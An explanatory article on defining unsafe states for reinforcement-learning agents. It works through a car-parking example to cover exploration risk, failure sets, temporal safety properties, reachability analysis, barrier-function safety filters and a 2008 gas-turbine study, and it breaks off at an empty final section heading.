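# Defining unsafe states for learning agents

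## How learning agents explore, and why lists of forbidden situations run out

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods by which a computer program, called an agent, learns to act through trial and error. The agent tries an action, receives a number that scores the result, and gradually shifts towards the actions that scored well. An agent that learns this way will sometimes try something harmful. Safe exploration is the problem of learning about an unfamiliar environment without causing unacceptable harm. To solve it, a person or procedure has to decide which situations are unsafe before the agent has been in them.

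### The parts of a learning problem

The *state* of a car driving towards a wall is a pair of numbers, its distance $d$ from the wall in metres and its speed $v$ in metres per second. Every tenth of a second, the agent driving the car picks an *action*: accelerate, which adds 0.5 metres per second to the speed; brake, which subtracts 0.5; or coast, which leaves the speed unchanged. The *dynamics* are the rule that determines the next state. Here, the distance shrinks by $0.1v$ at each step and the speed changes by the chosen amount. On a real road, wind and ice make the outcome uncertain, so in general the dynamics are a set of probabilities $p(s' \mid s, a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$.

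The *reward* is the score. Suppose the task is to park close to the wall. The agent loses one point per time step, ten points for every metre left between bumper and wall when the car stops, and 100 points if the car hits the wall. States, actions, dynamics and rewards make up a *Markov decision process*, or MDP. "Markov" means that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. The state therefore has to include the car's speed, because what happens next to two cars ten metres from the wall may be very different if one is moving faster.

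A *policy* is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the odds of each action, in every state. One approach to the wall, from the start until the car stands still or crashes, is an *episode*, after which a new one begins. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, the sum of the rewards to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

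The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far ahead the agent looks. Murphy (2024) works out in *Reinforcement Learning* that $\gamma = 0.95$ corresponds to about two seconds when each step lasts a tenth of a second. This matters for safety because a crash half a second away contributes about −77 points to the car's return, while the same crash five seconds away contributes about −8.

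### Why exploration finds the wall

At the start of training, the agent doesn't know which actions are good, so it picks them at random. If the car starts 30 metres from the wall and moves towards it at 10 metres per second, random accelerating and braking roughly cancel out, so the car stays near its starting speed and hits the wall about three seconds later. Nearly every early episode ends this way. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement of a set of simulated test environments, gives the example of a factory robot arm that may flail before it learns to assemble widgets and could hurt people working nearby.

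The randomness continues after the agent has learned something, because an agent that only repeated its best guess would never find out that another action is better. A common scheme, epsilon-greedy, takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one with a small probability $\varepsilon$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and the agent has already learned the best policy for its reward, which is to brake as late as possible and stop just short of the wall. From 10 metres per second, that takes 20 braking steps in a row, and the car hits the wall if the agent does anything else during them. At each step, the chance of a random action other than braking is $0.1 \times 2/3$, or about 6.7%. The chance of getting through all 20 steps is therefore $0.933^{20}$, or about 25%, so the car still hits the wall on roughly three approaches out of four, though sometimes at very low speed.

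Other methods explore by being optimistic about what the agent hasn't tried. One is the algorithm R-MAX, which Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) describe in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. Wherever the agent has too little experience of a transition, R-MAX adds a bonus $\xi$ equal to the largest reward available anywhere in the problem, and the agent maximises the discounted sum of $r + \xi$. The agent has never accelerated while moving at 15 metres per second two metres from the wall, so the bonus makes doing so look as attractive as the best move there is, and the agent tries it. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) add in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that exploration which follows one coherent plan over a long period could do more harm than random actions. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call most exploration methods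 "blind to the risk of actions".

A loss of 100 points does not by itself make the agent careful, partly because the agent receives the penalty only after a collision. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger gives another reason in a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site. Ordinary training encourages exploration within an episode because it can increase the reward in that same episode. But designers have to build in an incentive for exploration that improves later episodes, and this kind of exploration often lowers the current episode's reward. In a reply to the post, Aray, who worked on Safety Gym, repeats a joke about the result: with current methods, an agent needs millions of collisions with a wall before it learns to avoid one.

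The habit rests on a mathematical assumption. Proofs that an exploration method works usually assume that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that, as Moldovan and Abbeel put it informally, every mistake can be forgiven eventually. A simulator satisfies this assumption because a new episode restores the car, but a crashed robot helicopter cannot recover on its own. People seem to take into account that some mistakes are irreversible when they explore. Moldovan and Abbeel describe a novice pilot of a radio-controlled helicopter who lets it barely lift off, puts it straight back down, and tries out the controls only at heights where it would still land safely if switched off.

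Much of the field confines agents' crashes to simulation. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, credit simulators with most of reinforcement learning's successes. But they expect simulators to fall short where agents deal with people or very complex systems, and they expect training in those cases to move into the real world. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) states that every policy the agent uses during such training must be safe, not just the final one. The agent can't meet this requirement by stopping just before the unsafe state, because by then it may be too late. At 15 metres per second and two metres from a wall, it can no longer avoid a crash.

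### A rule for the helicopter

Engineers often get round all this by writing the danger in by hand. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a helicopter that learns to fly by reinforcement learning. A fixed routine monitors the altitude $h$. When the helicopter comes too close to the ground, the routine overrides the learned policy $\pi$ and runs a collision-avoidance sequence, such as spinning the propellers to gain height:

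$$a = \begin{cases} \text{climb} & \text{if } h < h_{\min} \\ \pi(s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Above $h_{\min}$ the agent may explore freely. The rule takes little compute, is easy to inspect, and can be written without a general theory of safety. Amodei and colleagues say it suffices only if there are few possible accidents and the designers know all of them before the agent starts. Similarly, a barrier around OpenAI's robot arm, or a switch that stops the arm whenever someone comes near, protects people however badly the arm flails.

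Even a rule this short relies on an assumption. Suppose the car's rule is "brake whenever the wall is less than five metres away". At 5 metres per second the car needs 2.75 metres to stop, so the rule works. At 10 metres per second it needs 10.5 metres, so it hits the wall despite following the rule. The right threshold depends on speed, because the car has to start braking before a collision becomes unavoidable. Similarly, the helicopter rule protects only a helicopter that can still climb away when the routine starts, and one in a steep dive may not be able to. Whoever chose $h_{\min}$ was relying on some knowledge of the dynamics, whether or not they wrote it down.

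### The argument against hard-coding

Amodei and colleagues go on to argue that hand-written rules run out. Their reasoning comes down to three premises and a conclusion.

1. Common exploration methods make no attempt to avoid dangerous states, and some of those states destroy the agent or trap it.
2. Hard-coded avoidance works when the possible failures are few and the designers know them all in advance.
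3. As agents become more autonomous and act in more complex domains, the possible failures become too many to anticipate. The examples are an agent running a power grid and one running a search-and-rescue operation.

Therefore hard-coding against every failure is unlikely to be feasible in such domains, and "a more principled approach to preventing harmful exploration seems essential".

The third premise is the empirical one, and the 2016 paper states it cautiously, saying that anticipating every failure "may" become harder and that the space of failures "could be quite large". It gives two examples but doesn't count the failures. Its discussion of side effects raises the same worry. A designer can penalise a robot for knocking over a vase while moving a box, but there may be many other kinds of damage to list, from shorted sockets to damaged walls. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016),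 in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, likewise call it "time consuming or even infeasible" to specify every scenario a robot may meet. These are good judgements of plausibility, but one could also test the premise. The operators of a grid could write down every failure they can think of before an agent starts work, log what then goes wrong, and see what share of the incidents was missing from the list. If that share fell quickly as they revised the list, hard-coding would be more practical than the argument suggests. For search and rescue, where every site is different, the share seems likely to stay high.

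The conclusion also does not fully follow from the premises, because a few rules can sometimes prevent failures that are too numerous to list. The barrier around the robot arm works without any list of the ways an arm can strike a person. But such broad rules also forbid useful behaviour. A search-and-rescue robot kept behind a barrier could not reach the people it is meant to rescue. OpenAI replies in roughly this way, saying that simple physical safeguards will not always be possible for systems that operate under a wide range of conditions. So the case against hard-coding is strongest where an agent has to work close to the things it could damage.

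### What "principled" leaves open

This argument shows why lists of forbidden situations are inadequate, but gives much less guidance on what would work. Amodei and colleagues follow it with half a dozen lines of research, from optimising for the worst case to checking risky actions with a human, which do not share a definition of danger. One of them, letting the agent explore freely within a region where nothing very bad can happen, assumes that the designers know of such a region. Ray and colleagues call defining safety a foundational problem and find competing definitions in the literature, including ones based on labels that people attach to states, agreement with human preferences, and the ability to reverse every mistake.

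Methods published ten years later still often assume that someone has already defined the safe states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) builds its set of admissible states from hand-specified variable ranges, boundaries, and obstacles. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) assumes both a predefined safe set and a starting policy that keeps the agent inside it, either written by hand or drawn from existing data. The paper acknowledges that staying inside the set may be trivial in some environments and challenging in others.

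This is more than hard-coding, because the inequality $d > 0$ rules out a collision with the wall at every speed and from every starting point, which no list of individual crashes could do. Some human input is still unavoidable. Turchetta and colleagues point out that without any prior knowledge about safety, nobody can ensure that every state an agent visits is safe. At the other extreme, *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) observes that full prior knowledge removes the need to learn what to avoid. It is reasonable to call a method "principled" when it falls between these extremes, with people supplying something small, such as an inequality or a set of judgements, and a stated procedure deriving from it a much larger set of states to avoid.

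Whether such a definition scales better than a list depends on what is growing. The number of kinds of failure may grow, as it does when the car leaves the test track and meets pedestrians, ice and other drivers. The 2016 argument is about this kind of growth.

The difficulty may be the number of variables in the state. At 100 values per variable, the car's two variables give 10,000 states, and six would give a trillion. A rigorous definition can do worse than a list when there are many variables, because comparing $d$ with five metres takes the same computation however complicated the rest of the world is. Moldovan and Abbeel define safety as being able to return home with a chosen probability. They proved that deciding whether any policy meets that definition is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every case. Their approximate algorithm handled grids of up to 50 by 100 cells.

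Lists of forbidden situations may also fall short because of the number of tasks. Amodei and colleagues note that a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so a definition of unsafe states that is separate from the task might serve for both. Ray and colleagues conjecture that constraints carry over between tasks more readily than rewards do.

### Four questions for any definition

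Any definition of an unsafe state, including a list, has to answer four questions, two of which are what counts as harm and which states make harm unavoidable before it happens. For the car, harm is contact with the wall, $d \le 0$. Harm is not always so easy to define. Aray gives the example of a robot arm whose motions never hit the table but still wear out the joints sooner than necessary.

An inequality that defines unsafe states affects the agent only if it lowers the agent's reward, restricts the policies the agent can choose, or blocks an action as the helicopter's routine does.

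To identify unsafe states before harm occurs, Turchetta and colleagues need a starting place already known to be safe, and similar states must be about equally safe. If the car has stopped comfortably from 20 metres, then 19 metres at the same speed is probably safe as well, and the agent can try shorter distances gradually. If safety can change abruptly from one state to the next, the agent has no such evidence.

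## Saying what counts as failure

The inequality $d \le 0$ picks out a *failure set*, the states in which the harm has already happened:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{(d, v) : d \le 0\}.$$

The condition does not depend on the speed $v$, so touching the wall at walking pace counts as a failure just as much as crashing into it at 15 metres per second. The definition could instead count only contact above one metre per second. A car one metre from the wall and travelling at 15 metres per second is still outside $\mathcal{F}$, because identifying the states that lead to failure is a separate step.

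### Sets, signed functions and costs

Outside toy examples, someone often picks a number as the boundary of the failure set. In the robot experiments in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), heating a pan of wax counts as a failure once the wax passes 72°C, and pouring rice counts as a failure once more than five grains have spilled. When nobody can write the boundary as an inequality, people can label examples. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) uses failures that a camera can show, such as a bag whose contents have spilled. In *AnySafe* (2025), the user gives the robot an image of a situation to avoid while the robot is running, and every state similar enough to the image is added to the failure set. For a software agent, a yes-or-no condition on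 a file or an account might define the set.

Even "never collide" is tedious to formalise, as Krasowski (2024) points out in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*. If the definition is too crude, standing still may be the only action a car can prove safe at a city junction. Krasowski and co-authors' planner for urban driving reached its goal significantly less often once it had to verify that crossing a junction was safe, and Krasowski attributes the drop to a definition that ignored right of way. For ships, they wrote the traffic rules in formal logic and checked them against about 500 recorded encounters between vessels. Compliance was plausibly high. This is a simple test of a definition, since one that classed most ordinary seamanship as failure would probably be wrong.

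A *signed function* $h(s)$ can carry more information than a set. Its sign defines the failure set, $\mathcal{F} = \{s : h(s) \le 0\}$, and its size can also show how close failure is. For the car, $h = d$ works, and so does a flag that equals $+1$ before contact and $-1$ afterwards, because both give the same failure set. But only $d$ shows how close the car is to failure, since the flag equals $+1$ at both two metres and 200 metres from the wall.

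The difference matters for a *safety filter*, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces the dangerous ones. Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function*, note that people can easily label an image as failed or not failed, but find it much harder to rate how close it is to failure. A classifier trained on such labels behaves like the flag. Nakamura and colleagues used the same labels but added a training penalty that stops $h$ from changing too steeply between safe and failed examples. In a simulation of a car steering between two round obstacles, the penalty cut the largest one-step jump in $h$ from 1.2 to 0.17, while $h$ classified failures about as accurately as before.

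A robot arm then lifted an open bag of sweets, with 20 trials from each of three starting positions. Without a filter, the arm spilled the sweets in 62% of trials and succeeded in the rest. Every filter prevented all the spills. But with the flag-like $h$, the arm stalled in 62% of trials and still succeeded in only 38%, whereas with the smoother $h$ it succeeded in 80%. The failure labels were identical, so the gain came from the shape of $h$ away from the boundary.

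A *cost function* assigns each step a number that measures the harm done in that step. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) covers both costs and sets of unsafe states. A set of unsafe states is equivalent to a cost of 1 for states in the set and 0 for all others. If the car's cost is its speed on contact, a scrape might cost 0.5 and a crash 15. A cost also suits harm with no sharp boundary, such as the joint wear in Aray's robot-arm example.

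Costs can also add up over time. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that has to reach a charging station before its total energy use exceeds its battery's capacity. No single stretch of driving is a failure here. The cost defines failure only together with a limit, and the limit may vary. Wachi and colleagues note, for example, that speed limits change during a drive.

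### Requirements on whole runs

The requirement in the battery example applies to a whole run of behaviour, and computer scientists have studied such requirements since the 1970s. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, divided the properties one might want to prove about a program into two kinds. A *safety* property states that "something will not happen", and a *liveness* property states that "something must happen".

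Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, give formal definitions of both. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states $\sigma$, repeating the last state forever if the program stops, and a property $P$ as the set of runs that satisfy it. In the notation of Tripakis (2019), in *Safety and Liveness*, $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \notin P \;\; \exists k \;\; \forall \rho : \;\; \sigma[1..k] \cdot \rho \notin P.$$

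Here $\sigma[1..k]$ is the first $k$ states of the run and $\rho$ is any continuation. Every run that breaks the requirement has done so by some step $k$, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. For "the car never touches the wall", $k$ is the step at which the car first touches the wall.

"The car eventually parks" is a liveness property because any finite stretch of driving can still be continued in a way that satisfies it. A car that has driven for an hour without parking may park in the next minute. With a deadline added, "the car parks within 60 seconds" is a safety property because an observer can see any violation at second 60.

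Alpern and Schneider prove that every requirement is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a requirement $P$, let $\bar{P}$ be the set of runs that never reach a point where satisfying $P$ becomes impossible. This is a safety property. Let $L$ contain every run in $P$ and every run outside $\bar{P}$. If a finite initial stretch of behaviour has no continuation in $P$, all its continuations lie outside $\bar{P}$ and are therefore in $L$. Every such stretch thus has a continuation in $L$, which makes $L$ a liveness property. The runs in both $\bar{P}$ and $L$ are exactly those in $P$.

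*Temporal logic* is a family of formal languages for writing such requirements. As Krasowski explains the notation, $\mathbf{G}(\varphi)$ means that $\varphi$ holds at every future step, $\mathbf{F}(\varphi)$ that it holds at some future step, and $\varphi_1 \mathbf{U} \varphi_2$ that $\varphi_1$ holds until $\varphi_2$ does. "Park without touching the wall first" is then $(d > 0)\, \mathbf{U}\, \text{parked}$. The ban on contact is the safety half of this requirement, and the parking is the liveness half. A car that never moves satisfies the safety half. A failure set can express only the safety half, so the incentive to complete the task has to come from elsewhere, usually the reward.

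Some requirements apply only to a set of runs. For example, "crash on fewer than one approach in a thousand" describes many runs under one policy. For this reason, some researchers treat safety as a property of policies rather than states.

### Adding memory to the state

In *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees*, Prashant and Easwaran (2026) observe that labelling individual states misses failures that depend on a sequence of states, such as a vehicle's average speed exceeding a limit over some period.

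Suppose the car's average speed over the last three steps must not exceed 10 metres per second. Two cars are in the state $(20, 10)$, which means they are 20 metres from the wall and moving at 10 metres per second. The first has been speeding up, through 9, 9.5 and 10, so its average is 9.5. The second has been slowing down, through 11, 10.5 and 10, so its average is 10.5 and it has broken the rule. No set $\mathcal{F}$ of distances and speeds can classify both cars correctly, because including $(20, 10)$ counts the first car as failed when it hasn't, and leaving it out misses the second car's violation.

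The rule is still a safety property, though, because three steps are enough to expose a violation. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024), Lamport recalls asserting in the 1977 paper that extra variables can turn any safety property into a condition on single states. For the car, the extra variables are the speed one step ago, $v'$, and the speed two steps ago, $v''$. At every step the old $v'$ becomes the new $v''$, and the old $v$ becomes the new $v'$. The failure set is then

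$$\mathcal{F}^{+} = \{(d, v, v', v'') : v + v' + v'' > 30\}.$$

At 100 values per variable, the state space grows from 10,000 states to 100 million. Most of the new states can never occur, because the car's speed changes by at most 0.5 per step. Each speed therefore has at most three possible predecessors, so each physical state has at most nine possible histories, and there are at most 90,000 states. Storing only $v'$ and a yes-or-no flag for whether the rule has already been broken reduces the number to 60,000.

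A longer window can add far more states. An average over ten seconds covers 100 steps, and 99 remembered speeds allow up to $3^{99}$, or about $1.7 \times 10^{47}$, histories per physical state. The electric car, by contrast, needs only a running total of the energy used, which at 100 levels multiplies the number of states by 100. The conversion always works in principle, but whether an agent can learn in the enlarged space depends on how compactly the past can be summarised.

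Prashant and Easwaran avoid the extra states by labelling whole or partial runs as safe or unsafe and estimating how likely each state is to belong to an unsafe run. The state $(20, 10)$ would get a probability between 0 and 1, depending on whether the current policy tends to arrive there by braking or by accelerating. This keeps the state space small, but a state's label may change whenever the policy does.

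### When the sensors cannot show the failure

The definitions so far assume that the agent knows its true state. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, the safe set contains true states, but the policy receives a noisy measurement. If the car's range sensor rounds down to the nearest metre, it reads 0 both when the car is 40 centimetres from the wall and when the car is touching it.

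Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, prove that a filter has to be wrong in at least one of two such cases. It makes the same decision whenever it gets the same input, so if an action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, it either allows a failure or refuses something harmless. To measure the damage, they group similar inputs and actions into cells and define the *overlap*:

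$$D_0 = \frac{\text{safe actions in cells that also contain an unsafe one}}{\text{all safe actions}}.$$

A filter that makes one decision per cell and blocks every recorded unsafe action must also refuse every safe action that shares a cell with one of them. If 40 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe action, the filter must refuse at least those 40.

In Mootz and colleagues' experiment, a planner steers a ball through a simulated maze with a randomly placed block that only the camera can detect. A neural network called an encoder compresses the camera images and the ball's position and velocity into a short list of numbers, which the filter uses as its input. They compared three ways of training the encoder and set every filter to accept about 2% of unsafe actions.

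| What the encoder learns from | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Unsafe actions accepted, block only | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what happens next | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The same, plus safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Safety labels only | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

The images contained the block, but the first encoder discarded it. This wasn't apparent from the overall error rate of 2%, and Mootz and colleagues found the problem only when they counted the hazards caused by the block separately. The third filter wasn't better on every measure, since 6% of its episodes ended in contact with a wall, compared with 1% or fewer for the others. The overlap also depends on cell size, and with twice as many cells it fell to about 85% for the first encoder and 37% for the third. All of these results come from one simulated maze.

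Better training of the encoder can't recover information that the sensor never recorded. In the wax experiment, Kim and colleagues compared a filter that used only a colour camera with one that also used a thermal camera. The colour-only filter failed to lift the pan off the hotplate in 17 of 20 trials, while the other lifted it every time. A classifier using the colour images was 87% accurate overall, but only 63% accurate when safe and overheated images counted equally. Kim and colleagues estimated that the colour images removed 22% of the uncertainty about whether the wax had overheated, compared with 80% for the thermal images.

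Kim and colleagues partly remedied the problem by using thermal images during training only. With just the colour camera, the resulting filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials, but earlier than necessary and at more varied temperatures. It had learned how to prevent overheating but could not detect when the wax was close to it.

In the rice experiment, the camera can detect a spill, but not whether an opaque bottle is full before the robot tips it. The colour-only model predicted a less than 20% chance of a spill for more than half of the movements that caused one. After Kim and colleagues tightened the threshold, the robot spilled rice from 14% of full bottles, but it also did not attempt to pour from 82% of empty ones. Adding a touch sensor to the robot's finger reduced the latter figure to 40% at the same spill rate.

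### Whose judgement makes it a failure

Alpern and Schneider think it is naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, because "bad things" is not a well-defined concept. Somebody has to judge what is bad. In the Alignment Forum discussion where Aray also commented, Hubinger and Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, disagreed about who that should be.

Shah said that machine learning currently defines safe exploration as the agent not making "an accidental mistake". Hubinger asks from whose point of view the mistake is accidental. For an engineer outside the system, any unintended failure is an accident. This definition is clear enough, but it covers most of AI safety. From the model's point of view, an accident would be a failure that it didn't intend or wouldn't endorse afterwards. That makes sense only for a system with coherent goals of its own, and avoiding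 such mistakes is then a matter of capability. A third option is to call anything that scores badly on the training objective an accident, but then every failure to generalise is an accident. Hubinger therefore prefers to describe safe exploration as improving exploration across episodes so that it sacrifices less reward in the current one.

Shah replies that current methods use the engineer's view. Engineers who want to train a self-driving car without any collisions already know what a collision is, and they use that knowledge to guide the training. Shah cites four papers and the algorithms tested in Safety Gym, and says none of them could reasonably be described as improving exploration from the agent's perspective rather than the engineer's.

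The parking car example mostly supports Shah's view. The car's agent could be just a table of estimated returns, with no intentions for a crash to violate. Defining a crash as accidental only when a random action replaces braking, the action with the highest estimated return, would exclude some crashes early in training. Accelerating may have the highest estimate then, and a resulting crash would not count as an accident even though it does the same damage.

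Judging failure by the training objective can rank a harmless stop as worse than a crash. A car that starts 30 metres from the wall at 10 metres per second and coasts into it loses 130 points before discounting, 30 for time and 100 for the crash. If the car brakes immediately instead, it stops 19.5 metres short of the wall but loses 215 points. The engineer's condition, $d \le 0$, correctly counts only the crash as a failure.

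Shah also asked Hubinger for a situation that counts as an accidental mistake but not as a problem of exploration across episodes, or the reverse. Hubinger offered none, doubting that "accidental mistake" had a clear enough meaning. Once an engineer defines failure as $d \le 0$, the car example includes both kinds of case. A fully trained car with exploration switched off may skid on ice and hit the wall, which is a failure without any exploration. A random action during training may leave the car three metres short, which lowers its score by 30 points but harms nobody.

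Hubinger's description is still useful as a goal for training methods because it isolates the harm that comes from experimenting. But it can't replace a definition of failure. Hubinger generally counts safety constraints as part of the objective, written in a different form, so somebody still has to write the wall into the objective. Shah agrees with Hubinger that the definition in terms of accidental mistakes doesn't make sense for powerful AI systems, because it relies on the perspective of an engineer outside the system.

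## Finding the states from which failure can no longer be avoided

The *backward reachable tube* contains the failure set and every state from which the agent cannot avoid failure, such as being one metre from the wall and moving towards it at 15 metres per second. All other states form the *safe set*. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) calls the safe set the viability kernel and defines it as the states from which at least one course of behaviour never fails.

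### Working backwards from the wall

The tube can be computed by starting from the failure set and repeatedly adding every state whose actions all lead into the current set:

$$\mathcal{B}_0 = \mathcal{F}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{k+1} = \mathcal{B}_k \cup \{s : f(s,a) \in \mathcal{B}_k \text{ for every action } a\}.$$

Here transitions are deterministic, and $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows $s$ after action $a$. After $k$ rounds, the set contains exactly the states from which the agent fails within $k$ steps whatever it does. The procedure stops when a round adds no new states.

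This is easy to follow by hand with a coarser version of the car. The road is divided into cells, and the speed is a whole number from 0 to 5 cells per step. At each step the driver brakes, coasts or accelerates, which changes the speed by −1, 0 or +1, and the car then moves forward by its new speed. The table gives the greatest distance from the wall, in cells, that belongs to the set after each round.

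| Speed | Failure set | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 0 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 9 | 10 |

In state $(5, 4)$, the car is five cells from the wall at speed 4. Accelerating takes it into the wall, coasting leads to $(1, 4)$, and braking leads to $(2, 3)$. Round 1 has already added both of those states, so round 2 adds $(5, 4)$. A fifth round adds no more states.

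The result has a simple formula. A car that brakes as hard as it can from speed $v$ covers

$$(v-1) + (v-2) + \dots + 1 + 0 = \frac{v(v-1)}{2}$$

cells before it stops. At speed 4 it needs six, so at a distance of five the car hasn't hit anything yet but a crash is certain. Even at six cells it touches the wall at speed 1, which counts as failure under $d \le 0$. The tube is therefore all states with $d \le v(v-1)/2$. Among the 120 states between 1 and 20 cells from the wall, it contains 20, and nobody had to list them.

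A safety filter can now let the agent do anything that keeps it in the safe set. At $(11, 4)$ the car may coast, because $(7, 4)$ is still safe, but it may not accelerate. At $(10, 4)$ it has to brake.

The same calculation works with the signed function $h$ instead of sets:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{h(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\right\}.$$

$V(s)$ is the lowest value of $h$ that the agent will reach from $s$ if it acts to keep that value as high as possible, and the tube is the set of states where $V(s) \le 0$. With $h = d$, the car has $V = d - v(v-1)/2$, which is the distance left after braking as hard as possible. At $(5, 4)$, $V = -1$ because even the hardest braking would stop the car one cell beyond the wall.

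### Chance and worst cases

On ice, a crash may be likely without being certain. Let $P(s)$ be the lowest probability of ever failing that any policy can achieve from $s$. It equals 1 in the failure set, and elsewhere

$$P(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a)\, P(s').$$

Someone then has to choose a threshold $\varepsilon$ and count every state with $P(s) > \varepsilon$ as unsafe. Suppose each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1 and leaves the speed unchanged. At speed 4, the best possible driver crashes with probability 34% from seven cells away, 13% from ten, 5.4% from eleven and 3.9% from twelve. With $\varepsilon = 5\%$, the unsafe states at this speed extend to eleven cells, and with $\varepsilon = 20\%$ only to nine. With $\varepsilon = 0$, only a parked car is safe, because a moving car's brakes might fail every time. An aircraft in gusty wind can't park, so even a tiny risk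 at each step adds up to near certainty over unlimited time. The definition therefore also needs a time limit.

The alternative to probabilities is to plan for the worst disturbance within some bound. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) calls a state safe if some policy avoids failure against every possible disturbance. Its main result is that safe demonstrations reveal the tube instead of the failure set. *Safety filtering of robotic manipulation under environment uncertainty* (2025) describes worst-case planning as a zero-sum game between an agent that seeks safety and an adversary. If a gust can push the moving car one extra cell per step, stopping from speed 4 takes $4 + 3 + 2 = 9$ cells instead of 6. Which states count as safe depends heavily on the bound. If the disturbance includes brake failure, the brakes fail at every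 step in the worst case, so again only a parked car is safe.

*Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* solves this game in continuous time. With $w$ for the disturbance and $f$ for the rate at which the state changes, the equation in Qadri and colleagues' paper is

$$\min\left\{h(s) - V(s,t),\ \frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \max_a \min_w \nabla V \cdot f(s,a,w,t)\right\} = 0, \qquad V(s,0) = h(s).$$

Time runs backwards from 0, and as $t$ goes to $-\infty$, $V$ converges to the value for an unlimited future. At least one of the two terms is zero at every state. If the first is zero, the system is as close to failure now as it will ever be. If the second is zero, the closest approach may come later, and $V$ stays constant along the path produced by the best action and the worst disturbance. Qadri and colleagues use this method as their reference because it returns the smallest possible unsafe set.

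A filter based on $V$ usually does nothing until the last safe moment and then takes over completely. *Control barrier functions* intervene earlier and more gently. A barrier function $b$ is positive inside the set that the agent must not leave, and the filter allows only actions that don't reduce it too quickly:

$$b(f(s,a)) \ge (1-\alpha)\, b(s), \qquad 0 < \alpha \le 1.$$

The filter picks whichever of these actions is closest to the one the agent proposed. The car's $V$ works as a barrier function, since braking leaves it unchanged. At $(11, 4)$, coasting would cut $V$ from 5 to 1, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the car already has to brake there. Finding a valid barrier function for a complicated system is hard, and Massiani and colleagues think it often amounts to designing an optimal controller. Learned values of $V$ aren't a ready substitute. Nakamura and colleagues found that when the training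 data come only from the safety policy, the estimates are inaccurate for the actions the task policy proposes, which a barrier filter has to assess.

### A gas turbine in 2008

An agent that doesn't know the dynamics has to learn the tube from experience. An early attempt is *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* by Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), several of them at Siemens. They call a transition *fatal* if its reward falls below a threshold, and they grade states by how close they are to one:

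- A state is *supercritical* if no policy can guarantee to avoid a fatal transition from it.
- It is *critical* if it isn't supercritical but at least one available action is fatal or leads to a supercritical state.
- It is *safe* if it is neither.

At speed 4, the car is supercritical up to six cells from the wall, critical from seven to fifteen, and safe at sixteen or more, where it can still stop in time even after accelerating. The safe set also includes the critical states, so Hans and colleagues use "safe" in a narrower sense.

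Their test was a simplified gas turbine with two variables, fuel $f$ and a damaging vibration called humming, $u$. Each step changes the fuel by at most 0.05, and the humming becomes $\max(2fu, f/5)$, so it tends to grow whenever the fuel is above one half. The reward is $4f^2 - ((u - f/5)/5)^2$, and a reward below −1 is fatal. Arriving at fuel 0.95 and humming 4 earns about 3.0, while the best policy averages 1.166, but this state is supercritical. Even if the operator cuts the fuel as fast as possible from then on, the next two rewards are 1.3 and −2.9, and the second is fatal.

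Hans and colleagues' method has two parts. A *backup policy* leads the turbine back to familiar states, and a *safety function* estimates the lowest reward that will follow if the agent takes an action and then hands over to the backup policy. They learned one version of the backup policy from

$$Q_{\min}(s,a) = \min_{s'} \min\left\{R(s,a,s'),\ \max_{a'} Q_{\min}(s',a')\right\}.$$

This is the recursion for $V$ with the reward in place of $h$ and a minimum over everything that might happen next.

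Neither experiment produced a fatal transition, and the policies trained on the resulting data averaged between 1.132 and 1.166. In one experiment the backup policy was a simple hand-written controller. In the other, the agent learned the backup policy from a teacher's run of only 324 transitions. The learned policy was worse at rescuing the turbine, so the safety function rejected actions unnecessarily early and the agent explored a smaller area. Hans and colleagues measured what a particular backup policy could rescue, which may be much less than what the best policy could.

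### From grids to safety critics

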